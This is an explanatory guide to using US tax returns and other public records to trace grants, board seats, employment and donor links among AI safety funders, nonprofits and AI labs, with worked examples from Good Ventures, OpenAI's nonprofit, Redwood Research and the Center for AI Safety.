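# Public data sources for mapping ties among AI safety funders, nonprofits and labs

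## What counts as a tie, and who has to disclose it

AI safety is the field of research and advocacy that aims to stop advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Donors from the technology industry have funded much of it, and many of its researchers have worked for or advised the companies whose systems worry them. So journalists, academics and critics keep asking whether AI safety is a set of separate organisations that happen to agree, or one closely connected network of funders, nonprofits and AI companies (called labs in the field). Most of the evidence comes from public records: tax returns, company registers, lists of grants, research papers and share filings.

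A Politico investigation in October 2023 made this kind of mapping prominent. It reported that Open Philanthropy, funded mostly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), which summarizes the investigation, says that Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three top lieutenants on AI legislation each had such a fellow, and that the one in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office had come straight from OpenAI. Politico described the fellows as part of an influence network pushing Washington to focus on long-term risks, which critics feared would crowd out rules that bind the companies now. Those Politico named acknowledged the funding but disputed what it meant. The congressional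 fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains and places them. Open Philanthropy spokesman Mike Levine said, in remarks carried by The New American, that Horizon was separate and that its founders had worked as consultants to the funder only until they could set up their own legal entity. Horizon's executive director, Remco Zwetsloot, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that he had run the project independently from the start, that Horizon takes no policy positions, and that it refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes.

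By autumn 2026 similar charges came from several political directions. The Trump administration attacked effective altruism, a movement whose followers try to do as much good as they can and often rank AI among the gravest dangers. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reported that critics called the attack a distraction from growing public concern about AI. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) tied organisations that warn about AI to allies of the lab Anthropic. From the left, Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argued that the movement's money increasingly goes to its own members.

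The charge matters most for the outside groups that test AI models. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, found recurring names among the members of the AI Evaluator Forum, twelve organisations that promote independent testing. For example, Rajiv Dattani sits on the board of the evaluator METR, was its chief operating officer, and was earlier a founding advisor at Transluce, another evaluator. Labs now give such groups deep access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that an evaluator hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. It is harder to settle whether a shared donor or an old job amounts to dependence, and the answer depends a good deal on the kind of tie.

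### The organisations that recur

- Coefficient Giving advises donors and recommends grants. It was Open Philanthropy until November 2025, so older records carry the older name. When it announced the change, Coefficient Giving (2025) put its giving with Moskovitz and Tuna at over $4 billion.
- Good Ventures is the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, and it pays many of the grants that Coefficient Giving recommends.
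- The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs rounds in which advisers recommend grants, most of them for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn to pay.
- The Future of Life Institute is a think tank on the risks of AI. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025).
- The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations from effective altruists and makes mostly small grants, many to individual researchers.
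- Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, develops the Claude models. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, as KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reported.
- OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit and took in about $137 million in donations over its first four years. Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to it in 2017.

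### Five kinds of tie

A tie is a recorded relation between two people or organisations. The definition excludes influence and agreement because records rarely show either. For example, in a forum post, *Horizon Institute for Public Service is not x-risk-pilled*, an AI safety advocate complained that most of Horizon's people do not believe AI threatens human extinction, and that some fellows work against efforts to reduce that risk. Other readers reported different experiences with a minority of them. The post is one person's impression, but it shows why a grant from a funder with strong views is weak evidence of the recipient's views.

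Most maps of the field rest on five kinds of tie.

| Tie | Direction | Amount | Start and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | From funder to recipient | A sum of money | A date of award or payment, sometimes a term |
| Board seat | From person to organisation; none between two organisations with a director in common | None, apart from any fee | Appointment and departure |
| Employment | From person to employer; between organisations, from the earlier employer to the later | A salary, seldom public | First and last day, often known only to the year |
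| Shareholding | From owner to company | A number or percentage of shares, with a value that moves | Purchase and sale, often unpublished |
| Co-authorship | None | None, though a count of joint papers can stand in | One publication date and no end |

A grant in this field often involves three parties. An adviser proposes a recommended grant, but a donor or charity must still pay it, so the body that chose the recipient may not be the one that sent the money. Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* lists $2.9 million in seed funding for Horizon from Open Philanthropy and then $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, "another nonprofit organization" of the same couple. That is legally correct, but Open Philanthropy advised Good Ventures on its giving, so a map that shows them as independent funders would probably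 count one decision-maker twice. The 2023 date could also mislead, because the $11.8 million is more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit and may well have been meant to last several years.

A board seat, in the strict sense, carries a vote on how the organisation runs. Two organisations have an interlock when one person sits on both boards. For example, Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists Tuna, Moskovitz and Alexander Berger on the four-person boards of both Coefficient Giving LLC and Coefficient Giving Research. These shared seats show only that two parts of one group have the same leadership, so recording the parts as separate organisations would make the field look denser than it is. The LLC's fourth seat is more informative because its holder, Elie Hassenfeld, co-founded GiveWell, a nonprofit that recommends charities. Open Philanthropy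 began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures and became independent in June 2017. GiveWell (2017) describes GiveWell and Open Philanthropy as having separate governing bodies, but a GiveWell founder can still sit on one of them.

Advisory roles generally carry no vote, though maps often mix them in with board seats. Jason Matheny, chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a think tank that has hosted Horizon fellows, once sat on Horizon's advisory board.

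Employment links a person to an employer, and it links two organisations only when someone has worked for one and then the other. Page Hedley, who heads the evaluator Guidelight, was previously a policy and ethics advisor at OpenAI, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and AI program director at Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors. Bak-Coleman takes careers like this as a sign of how intertwined evaluators are with industry and effective altruist money. Zwetsloot answered the same charge about Horizon by saying that some former lab employees are quite critical of the labs because of what they saw there. Both can be true, and a list of past jobs isn't enough to tell which applies to a given person.

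Employers normally both pay people and assign their work, but the Horizon fellowships separate the two. Horizon pays most fellows a base salary of $105,000 a year, while a Senate office or an agency assigns their work. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 permits this arrangement. Much of the dispute over the Politico report is about which of these two relationships matters. Critics such as Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, see a conflict of interest because Horizon pays the fellows. Horizon responds that the host organisation entirely drives the fellow's work.

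A shareholder, unlike a grantmaker, gains if the company prospers. But a shareholding can also be philanthropic. Omidyar Network, the philanthropic venture of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, took a stake in Anthropic in 2024 with the stated aim of maintaining ethical commitments. Proceeds from shares can later fund grants. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated rogue agents at OpenAI, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and that the next wave of such grants depends on the labs listing their shares. If that is right, organisations that scrutinise the labs will depend more on wealth that the labs created, even where no lab pays them.

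Co-authorship is the weakest of the five kinds of tie. It shows that people worked on one piece of research, and it has no payer, senior party or end date. A few papers with very long author lists can also dominate a map, because a paper with *n* authors produces *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 3 pairs for three authors and 435 for thirty.

### The legal forms

The legal forms of two organisations largely determine how much of a tie between them the public can see. Coefficient Giving is a convenient first example because the grants it recommends come from several kinds of legal body.

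Charities exempt from US tax under section 501(c)(3) are either public charities or private foundations. A public charity usually raises money from many donors or runs its own programmes. Coefficient Giving Advisors, Inc is a public charity and files Form 990, the annual public return of most US tax-exempt organisations. A private foundation typically gets its money from one donor, family or company and mainly makes grants. The Good Ventures Foundation is a private foundation and files Form 990-PF, which must list every grant it pays. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, private foundations also face stricter rules. They must distribute at least 5% of their assets a year, may not lobby, face penalties for many transactions with their own donors and directors, and generally may not keep more than 20% of a company's voting stock.

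A donor who wants to lobby can set up a 501(c)(4), a tax-exempt advocacy organisation, alongside a foundation. The Coefficient Giving Action Fund is one. A 501(c)(4) can lobby without limit, and it can take part in election campaigns as long as campaigning is not its main activity. Its donors get no tax deduction, and it does not have to name them publicly.

Some philanthropists use a limited liability company (LLC), an ordinary private business form, because it frees them from nearly all of these rules, including the requirement to file a public return. An LLC's owners can set their own governance rules and even take the assets back. Coefficient Giving LLC makes no grants, but it employs the staff who investigate and recommend them. The least transparent type of organization therefore chooses the recipients, while a different organization pays them and may have to report the payments.

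A donor-advised fund is an account at a sponsoring charity. The donor recommends grants from the account, and the sponsor legally makes them. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation is a large sponsor, though the Washington Examiner mistakenly calls the foundation itself a donor-advised fund. The records list the sponsor, not the account holder, as the giver.

A fiscal sponsor does something similar at the receiving end. It is a charity that receives and manages money for a project with no charitable status of its own. Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, was for some years the fiscal sponsor of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, so a grant meant for Epoch in those years could appear under Rethink Priorities' name. Horizon began in a similar way. Zwetsloot had no 501(c)(3) at first, so Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate the fellowship and provided almost $3 million for the 2022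 class.

Most of the labs are companies. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that its directors must weigh alongside stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic is one under Delaware law, which requires it to report on that benefit to its stockholders every two years, but not to the public. OpenAI moved its business from a nonprofit into a "capped-profit" company under a nonprofit board in 2019. The business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and the nonprofit still controls it.

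In Britain the usual legal form is the charitable company, which has members instead of shareholders and whose directors are also its charity trustees. One example is Effective Ventures Foundation, which long housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and other effective altruism projects. A charitable company must file with two registers, one for companies and one for charities.

### What silence means

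Laws require some of these records and specify who must report, what they must report and by when, so a missing entry can be informative. If a foundation must list every grant and a recipient is missing, then either the foundation did not pay that recipient directly that year or its return is wrong. The missing entry does not rule out ties that the form doesn't cover.

Horizon's early funding shows how narrow that can be. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page that compiles tax filings, lists one grant from the Good Ventures Foundation in 2023 and none in 2022. Compilers make mistakes, but if the original return agrees, the foundation itself paid Horizon nothing in 2022. Moskovitz and Tuna's money could still have supported Horizon that year, when Open Philanthropy was backing the first class of fellows. Grantable also lists about $6.5 million from the Silicon Valley Community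 Foundation in 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Governance* page included donor-advised funds among the bodies that most commonly award its recommended grants, so some or all of that sum may have been given on its advice. It may equally have come from someone else, and Grantable's list doesn't show which.

Organisations publish other records voluntarily, such as grant lists (tables of grants on a funder's website), staff pages and conflict-of-interest statements. The publisher decides what to include and may change it at any time, so a missing entry is very weak evidence that no tie exists. For example, if a name disappeared from Coefficient Giving's page about its boards, an outsider could not tell whether the person had resigned or the organisation had only edited the page.

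Voluntary disclosure can reveal ties that required disclosure does not. In 2023, The Chronicle of Philanthropy named the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund among Horizon's supporters. Grantable's list includes no funder of that name, perhaps because the money passed through a sponsor that is listed.

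## US tax returns: directors, grants paid and related parties

Form 990 and Form 990-PF hold most of the public evidence about boards and grants in American AI safety. Candid, a nonprofit that compiles data on charities, gets about 75% of its grants data from such returns, according to Clerkin and Koob's *The data/crisis catch-22* (2022). Directors' names and individual grant amounts are fairly safe to copy from a return. Revenue, dates and ownership information need more care because they depend on accounting rules and the filer's fiscal year.

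### Form 990, part by part

OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 is a good example because it covers a charity that controlled one of the largest AI companies and also made grants for safety research. The return uses the name OpenAI Foundation, which the nonprofit adopted on October 28, 2025, but it describes the nonprofit as it was in 2024, when the business was still a capped-profit company.

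In Part VII, the filer must name every current director, trustee and officer, paid or not, along with its key employees and its five highest-paid other employees above $100,000. It must also list some former insiders, such as a former officer who still received more than $100,000. One column gives each person's pay from the filer and another gives their pay from related organisations.

OpenAI's nonprofit paid the people on the list $12,933, all of it to its treasurer and secretary, while related organisations paid them $1.55 million. All nine directors received some of that $1.55 million, from $53,494 for Zico Kolter to $143,702 for Lawrence Summers. OpenAI still counted eight of the nine as independent, presumably all but the chief executive, Sam Altman. This fits the IRS definition, which disregards reasonable fees for serving on a board, so a director counted as "independent" on a Form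 990 may well be paid by a related company.

Altman's row shows five hours a week for the nonprofit and 35 for related organisations. Schedule J, which details pay, shows that three people on the list took part in a scheme that paid them in profits interests, a form of equity, in a related organisation. The return does not name them or give the value the interests had reached.

Part VII includes well-paid staff, so it also records employment. *Openai Inc*, a page in the news organisation ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer database, collects nine years of OpenAI's lists. They show Dario Amodei as research director in 2018, paid $384,167, and Christopher Olah as technical staff in 2019. Both later co-founded Anthropic. The record became less complete after OpenAI moved its business into a company. The nonprofit's expenses fell from $51.5 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, and by 2024 it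 reported one employee. People who joined OpenAI later mostly worked for companies that don't file Form 990.

The lists can also point to an interlock. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, appears as an OpenAI director from 2017 to 2021. ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* lists him as treasurer of Redwood in 2021 and 2022 and as a director until November 2023. Both organisations therefore listed him for 2021, but a return covers anyone who served for any part of the year, so the two terms may not have overlapped. Redwood also listed him that year as treasurer, a role that may or may not come with a board seat. The full return has a tick-box for board membership, which ProPublica's summary leaves out.

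Schedule I lists grants within the United States. Filers must list every organisation that received more than $5,000, with its address, its employer identification number (EIN, a nine-digit number assigned by the IRS), and the amount and purpose of the grant. OpenAI's schedule for 2024 has 22 rows totalling $7,610,333. Fourteen of them, worth $4.9 million, give the purpose as "Superalignment Research Grant", OpenAI's term for work on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. These grants went to thirteen institutions, because the University of Michigan has two rows. OpenAI also paid $1 million to Meridian Prime Inc for an "AI Safety Fund", so Meridian Prime was probably passing the money on to others whom the return doesn't name. A PDF copy of the return in circulation prints the whole table twice, so copying every row would double the total. Comparing the sum of the rows with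 the total grants in Part IX of the form makes such errors easy to catch.

Schedule F covers grants abroad and is much less useful for mapping because it does not name recipients. A filer that gives a foreign organisation more than $5,000 must report only the region, purpose and amount. A US public charity that funded a research group in Oxford, for example, would show a grant to Europe. OpenAI reported no foreign grants for 2024, but the missing names are a real gap for other funders in the field, since much of AI safety is in Britain.

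Schedule L covers loans, grants, business transactions and excessive benefits involving insiders, who include directors, key employees, founders, substantial contributors and their families. Filers generally report a business transaction if the year's payments exceed $100,000, or if a single deal exceeds $10,000 or 1% of the filer's revenue, whichever is greater. An entity counts as an insider if insiders control at least 35% of it. Two charities that only share a director therefore would not usually report a grant between them on Schedule L, so anyone mapping these ties has to find shared directors by comparing the charities' Part VII lists.

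ProPublica flags OpenAI's 2016 and 2017 returns as reporting conflict-of-interest transactions. On its 2024 return, OpenAI answered no to every question that would have required a Schedule L. Those questions cover only transactions to which the nonprofit was a party, so the answers give little information about dealings between its directors and the company.

Schedule R lists related organisations, which are roughly those that the filer controls, those that control it, and those under the same control. OpenAI listed thirteen. The nonprofit wholly owned OpenAI GP LLC, which directly controlled OpenAI Holdings LLC, OpenAI Global LLC, Aestas LLC and OpenAI LLC. OpenAI LLC had subsidiaries in Ireland, Singapore, France, Japan, Britain and Canada. OpenAI left blank the columns for its share of each entity's income and assets and for its percentage ownership. In a note, it described its stake as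 a small investment interest, plus a right to all profits above the caps on what investors and employees could receive.

The OpenAI nonprofit's balance sheet was a poor guide to its tie to the company, which the controlling-entity column in Schedule R showed correctly throughout. The nonprofit reported total assets of $14.7 million at the end of 2024. A year later, its interests in the company were worth about $167 billion, with $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Most of this roughly eleven-thousandfold difference must come from a change in what the nonprofit held and how it valued it, rather than from the company's growth.

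Schedule R names related organisations but not their directors. This omission hardly mattered for OpenAI in 2024, because the nonprofit's board governed the whole group. The October 2025 restructuring gave the company its own board, which initially included every foundation director except Kolter. Form 990 lists the foundation's directors, but a reader needs the company's announcements to identify the company's directors. The overlap is contentious. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that the foundation's governance has alarmed nonprofit leaders more than its size has, and that a coalition called Eyes on OpenAI has grown to more than 60 organisations.

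### How Form 990-PF differs

Form 990-PF is better than Form 990 for tracing grants. It has no $5,000 floor, and the smallest grant in one Good Ventures return was $2,539, according to Grantexec's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a commercial page that compiles the foundation's filings. Form 990-PF also names recipients abroad, so Good Ventures' list includes the British charity Effective Ventures Foundation. Part XIV separates grants paid during the year (line 3a) from grants approved for future payment (line 3b). Schedule I of Form 990 doesn't separate them, so it can be hard to tell from a public charity's return whether a sum is a whole grant or one instalment. The foundation's return also lists its shareholdings and includes questions about self-dealing in place of Schedule L.

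A foundation's expenses, which follow its books, can also differ from its disbursements, which count the cash it paid out during the year. In the year to June 2023, Good Ventures recorded $423 million in expenses but only $338 million in charitable disbursements, according to ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*. The gap probably means that Good Ventures had promised some grants but not yet paid them.

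For the year to June 2024, both figures were about $377 million. The foundation received $801 million in contributions that year, had total revenue of $1.51 billion, and ended the year with assets of $7.94 billion. Its directors were Cari Tuna, Dustin Moskovitz and Divesh Makan, and it paid none of them.

### One grant from both ends

Good Ventures has funded the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit best known for a widely signed statement on the risk of human extinction. Grantexec lists two grants to the center for general support under the heading 2024, one of $5.16 million and one of $4.03 million.

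That date is wrong, or at least misleading. Grantexec gives total assets of $5,863,998,880 for 2024, exactly the figure ProPublica gives for the year ending June 2023, so Grantexec seems to label returns by the year of filing. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc* lists two Good Ventures grants, totaling $9,185,729, under 2023. These are almost certainly the same two grants, and anyone who combined the pages without checking would count them twice. Good Ventures must have paid them between July 2022 and June 2023, but its return doesn't give more exact dates.

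The Center for AI Safety uses the calendar year, so the foundation's year overlaps two of the Center's. The Center reported total revenue of $6,660,060 for 2022, according to Cause IQ, another site that compiles returns. The two grants together exceed that by about $2.5 million, so the Center cannot have booked both in full in 2022. Good Ventures supplied about 77% of the Center's revenue that year if only the larger grant belongs to 2022, and none if neither does. Pooling the two years is safer. The newsletter essay *Who Funds the Watchdogs* does this, and puts Open Philanthropy's share of the Center's operating revenue in 2022 and 2023 at nearly half.

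The foundation's return lists the recipient's name, the amount and the purpose, "general support". The grantee's return shows how the organisation used its money overall, including who ran it and what it paid them. The public copy omits contributors' names, so of the two returns, only the foundation's identifies the donor. Neither return records that Open Philanthropy advised on the grant, or how many years the money was meant to last.

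Grantable builds its list of the Center's funders entirely from the funders' tax returns. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation comes after Good Ventures, with $2.5 million, though that money may have come from a donor-advised fund the foundation sponsors. OpenAI is further down, with $333,333 in 2024. The match is firm because OpenAI's Schedule I lists the Center's EIN, 88-1751310. The amount is a third of $1 million, which suggests an instalment of a larger grant, though the schedule doesn't describe it that way.

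Good Ventures' entries do not include recipients' EINs. Form 990-PF has the fullest list of grants but the weakest identification of recipients, since it requires their names and addresses but not their EINs. The Aspen Institute's *Comments on U.S. Tax-Exempt Income Tax Return, Form 990 Series* (2025), submitted to the IRS on behalf of a group of charities, data providers and scholars, criticizes this omission. It asks for the number on both forms because a map of private foundations and their grantees is difficult to build without it.

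Names alone often don't identify a grant recipient. Good Ventures' list has entries for both the "Effective Ventures Foundation" and "Centre For Effective Altruism Usa Inc", which are separate legal bodies within one family of projects that has changed its names. Addresses should help to tell such bodies apart, but they pick up errors between the return and the websites. Grantexec places Georgetown University in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in Berkeley, California. It also has two entries for the Center for AI Safety, one in San Francisco and the other in "Palto Alto". A program that required the name and city to match would treat these entries as two organisations.

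### Getting the returns, and how late they come

The IRS publishes electronically filed returns in bulk as XML, a machine-readable format, mostly in monthly batches. The files are free and contain the full return with every schedule, but they are awkward to use. The Aspen Institute noted that users had to download the entire series, more than a terabyte, to find out which returns were new.

Most people will do better with ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer, which shows summary figures and officers for each year, links to the full documents, and lets programmers query the data. It doesn't cover organisations with under $50,000 in revenue, which need only send the IRS a short electronic notice, so a new AI safety group may exist for a year or two before any return appears. The summary omits most of the schedules, so it is worth opening the full return for anything important.

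A return is due on the 15th day of the fifth month after the filer's year ends. For a calendar-year charity that is May 15, and an automatic six-month extension moves it to November 15. OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety have both used the full extension. OpenAI's *Related Organizations and Unrelated Partnerships* (2022), the Schedule R from its 2021 return, has a submission date of November 15, 2022. The IRS received the Center's 2022 return on November 15, 2023. Altman signed OpenAI's 2024 return on Monday, November 17, 2025, which was the deadline because the 15th fell on a Saturday. Good Ventures' year ends in June, so its return is due in mid-November, or mid-May with an extension.

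The IRS releases returns some time after they are filed. According to Clerkin and Koob, before the pandemic Candid usually had comprehensive data for a given year about 18 months to two years after that year ended, and after 2020 the delay grew to nearly three years. Delays were worse for private foundations, and in September 2022 Candid still had only about 76% of the Form 990-PFs it expected for 2019.

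Williams and Akaakar (2023) give a higher figure in *IRS Delays and Other Barriers to Data Mean Real Risks for Nonprofits*. Citing Clerkin and Koob, they put the earlier delay at 14 to 18 months from filing to release, and the later one at well over 36 months. This looks like a mistake, because Clerkin and Koob counted from the end of the tax year, and many charities don't file until five to eleven months after that. Nearly three years from the end of the tax year is the better figure for the longest delays.

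The backlog has since eased. According to the Aspen Institute, the significant delays occurred between 2020 and 2023. It reported in September 2025 that the IRS was again releasing XML files regularly, after an outage of about a month earlier that year. Bulk downloads of the PDF versions had been unavailable since February. The Center for AI Safety's 2022 return reached Cause IQ on January 9, 2024, 55 days after the IRS received it.

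One return isn't enough to establish a typical delay, but if about two months is now normal, most of the wait comes from the filing rules. For a calendar-year charity that takes the full extension, a grant paid in December becomes public about 13 months later, and one paid in January takes about two years. The funder's and recipient's records of a grant can also appear at different times. Cause IQ added the $5.16 million from Good Ventures in July 2024, six months after it posted the Center's own return.

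Some grants are missing from the public files. Among funders that reported giving at least $500,000, Candid found more than 2,000 returns for fiscal years 2019 to 2024 whose XML files had no grant list or only part of one. In some, the only "recipient" was a phrase such as "See attachment", and the attachment was often missing from the PDF as well. The Aspen Institute doesn't say how many returns Candid checked, so this gives no error rate. Still, a foundation may have paid and properly reported a grant that doesn't appear in its public return. The obvious precaution is to add up the listed grants and compare the sum with the total that the foundation reports having paid.

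### Redwood Research's revenue in 2024

Redwood Research, which studies how to keep advanced AI systems under control, reported revenue of $10,036,347 for 2023 and $22,060 for 2024. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* opens with these figures as an example of how fragile outside scrutiny of AI companies is. The essay refers to "the donors who stopped giving", but it also says the drop could be due to a deliberate decision, a shift in priorities or the end of a grant cycle.

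A charity can correctly report revenue on its Form 990 in a different year from the one when it spends the money, or even the one when the funder pays it. Under US accounting rules, a charity that receives an unconditional promise of money generally records the full amount as revenue immediately. A three-year grant of $9 million would appear as roughly $9 million in the first year and nothing in the next two, even if the funder paid $3 million a year. A one-off payment meant to last three years would look the same.

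ProPublica has Redwood's figures for all four years:

| Year | Contributions | Expenses | Net assets at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $13,900,000 | $2,341,569 | $11,562,679 |
| 2022 | $11,974,000 | $12,759,191 | $10,853,382 |
| 2023 | $9,398,000 | $12,590,834 | $8,298,895 |
| 2024 | $9,659 | $2,922,498 | $6,497,522 |

In 2021 Redwood reported nearly six times as much revenue as it spent, so from the start its funders were giving well before it needed the money. It drew down the surplus slowly and still had $6.5 million at the end of 2024, enough for more than two years at that year's rate of spending. An organisation in that position has little reason to seek more money, as do its funders to provide it.

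The essay overlooks the fall in Redwood's spending, which matters as much as the fall in revenue. Redwood spent 77% less in 2024 than in 2023. It had employed 38 people in 2022, according to Intellispect's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, and four of the technical staff on its 2023 list left between June and November of that year. Some of the apparent shrinkage may come from Redwood moving Constellation, a shared workspace for AI safety researchers, into a separate organisation, which would take a good deal of revenue and spending with it. One manager's title in 2022 was head of operations for Constellation, and in 2023 three of Redwood's officers were also paid by a related organisation, which would fit such a move.

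Redwood's total assets fell from $12 million at the end of 2023 to $6.5 million at the end of 2024. The essay also describes this drop, but says it took two years. About two-thirds of it matches a fall in what Redwood owed, from $3.7 million to $63,000. Net assets, which subtract debts, fell by only $1.8 million. That is less than the year's $2.9 million deficit, so about $1.1 million must have been added through an adjustment outside revenue.

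None of this proves that Redwood had multi-year grants. Better evidence would come from the balance sheet in the full return, which has two relevant lines that ProPublica's summary omits. Pledges and grants receivable would show promised money not yet received, and net assets with donor restrictions can include money reserved for later years. It is also possible that Redwood shrank because a funder had told it not to expect more money, which a tax return would not record.

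The filings show that Redwood recorded no significant new gift in 2024. Still, they fit large, irregular grants followed by spending from reserves much better than they fit a charity whose funding had stopped. The OpenAI nonprofit's contributions fell just as steeply that year, from $5.0 million to $4,433, and nobody took that to mean OpenAI was running out of money.

The essay's wider point about dependence is better supported. By its count, Open Philanthropy's database lists about $25 million in grants to Redwood. If most of that belongs to 2021 to 2023, grants recommended by Open Philanthropy made up the majority of the $35.3 million in contributions that Redwood reported for those years. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has since backed Redwood with the $36 million grant that Stan reported. If Redwood records that grant all at once, its revenue will jump in one return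 and may well drop sharply in the next, with no change in its support.

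## Donors that US filings leave unnamed

Redwood's returns show exactly how much it received in contributions but not who gave it, and the same is true of nearly every AI safety charity in the United States. Outsiders mostly learn who gave from donors' own public returns. Many donors don't have to file one, and others give through an intermediary whose name appears in place of theirs.

### Schedule B

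Schedule B is the attachment on which a tax-exempt organisation lists its large contributors. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024) set the usual threshold at $5,000 a year from one donor. Charities with broad public support can instead list only donors who gave more than both $5,000 and 2% of the year's contributions. Under this rule, a charity that received $700,000 in contributions would list only donors who gave more than $14,000. The Center for AI Safety reported revenue of $6.66 million for 2022. If nearly all of that was contributions and the Center used the 2% rule, someone could have given it $130,000 without being listed even in the copy filed with the IRS.

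Who gets to see the names depends on the filer's legal form:

| Filer | Names go to the IRS | Names are public |
|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Yes | Yes |
| Public charity | Yes | No |
| 501(c)(4) | Only if the IRS asks | No |
| Political organisation under section 527 | Usually | Usually |

Since a Treasury change in 2020, 501(c)(4)s write "N/A" in place of donors' names in their filings, though they must still keep the names in their own records. Private foundations' returns do name donors, but this is of limited help because most of these foundations have a single donor who is already known. For example, the Good Ventures Foundation's return should name the donor, probably familiar to most readers, who gave it $801 million in the year to June 2024.

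A public charity may withhold only names, addresses and details that would clearly identify a contributor. The amounts are supposed to stay public, so they can sometimes be matched to grants that a likely donor has published. For example, the Center's revenue totals don't show which year it received the two Good Ventures grants, but a row of $5.16 million on its 2022 Schedule B would make it almost certain that the larger one arrived that year. A round sum such as $500,000 is much weaker evidence, since several donors may have given that amount. Each row gives one donor's total for the year, so two grants from the same funder in the same year would appear as one figure.

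According to the IRS, donors' names are also public if a charity listed them on its original application for tax exemption. Many AI safety groups are young enough that their founding donors still matter, so their applications are worth requesting.

### The Good Ventures transfer of 2017

Before Moskovitz and Tuna gave through the Good Ventures Foundation, they used an older organisation called just Good Ventures. It filed Form 990 as a public charity because it was a supporting organisation, a charity that exists to support another. It supported the Silicon Valley Community Foundation (SVCF), which sponsors donor-advised funds.

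Siviq's *Good Ventures*, a page that reproduces the older body's 2017 return, shows how close Good Ventures and SVCF were. They shared an address in Mountain View, California. Good Ventures paid SVCF $140,000 for SVCF's employees to run it day to day, and Emmett Carson, then SVCF's chief executive, sat on its board with Moskovitz and Tuna.

As a public charity, Good Ventures also did not have to name its donors in the public copies of its tax returns. The yearly figures in ProPublica's *Good Ventures* add up to about $449 million in contributions between 2011 and 2018, nearly all of it presumably from Moskovitz and Tuna.

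In 2017 Good Ventures made $187.3 million in grants, of which $172 million (92%) went to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation (SVCF) for the grantmaking of the Open Philanthropy Project Fund, a donor-advised fund. The rest of its US grants went to causes such as road safety, deworming research and fusion reactors, and none of the stated purposes mentions AI. Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI that year, but OpenAI is not among the grantees listed. If OpenAI received any of the money in 2017, another body paid it.

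The public can trace the $172 million to SVCF only because Good Ventures was a charity that filed its own public return. If Moskovitz and Tuna had given the money to the fund themselves, their names would not have appeared in any public return.

SVCF's Schedule I lists the grants from all its accounts in one table, without showing which account each grant came from. Schedule D, another attachment to Form 990, gives the number of donor-advised funds and their combined contributions, grants and value, but no information about individual funds. The 5% payout rule for private foundations does not apply to donor-advised funds, and they have no deadline for spending the money, so a grant from the 2017 transfer might have left SVCF that December or several years later.

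So the returns don't show whether the $2.5 million that SVCF gave the Center for AI Safety came from the Open Philanthropy Project Fund or from an unrelated donor with an account at the same sponsor. The best way to tell is to look for a matching entry on Open Philanthropy's own grant list, though funders can leave grants off such lists. Adding a matched grant to the $172 million would count the same money twice, once when it entered the fund and again when it left.

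The older Good Ventures closed soon afterwards. For the fiscal year that ended in October 2018, it reported $100.2 million in expenses and no remaining assets. A search for "Good Ventures" today mostly turns up the private foundation, which has a different EIN and doesn't list the 2017 transfer as its own.

### Individuals, companies, sponsors and foreign donors

Individuals file no Form 990, and their own tax returns are confidential. This matters in AI safety because Jaan Tallinn pays for most of the grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends. If a gift was large enough, the recipient would name him on the Schedule B it sends to the IRS, but the public copy would omit his name. His giving is publicly known because he, the fund and the recipients have chosen to publish it. Musk's $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute is known for the same reason. Lab employees can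 also give away Anthropic shares without any public return naming them.

Limited liability companies and ordinary corporations are just as free to give without filing a public list of grants.

When a project has a fiscal sponsor, the filings may not name the project either, because only the purpose column of a funder's return might mention it. If the funder enters "general support" there, a reader can't tell which project received the money. The sponsor's own return combines the project's income with the sponsor's other income, and Part VII lists the sponsor's directors, so the person who runs the project may not be named anywhere.

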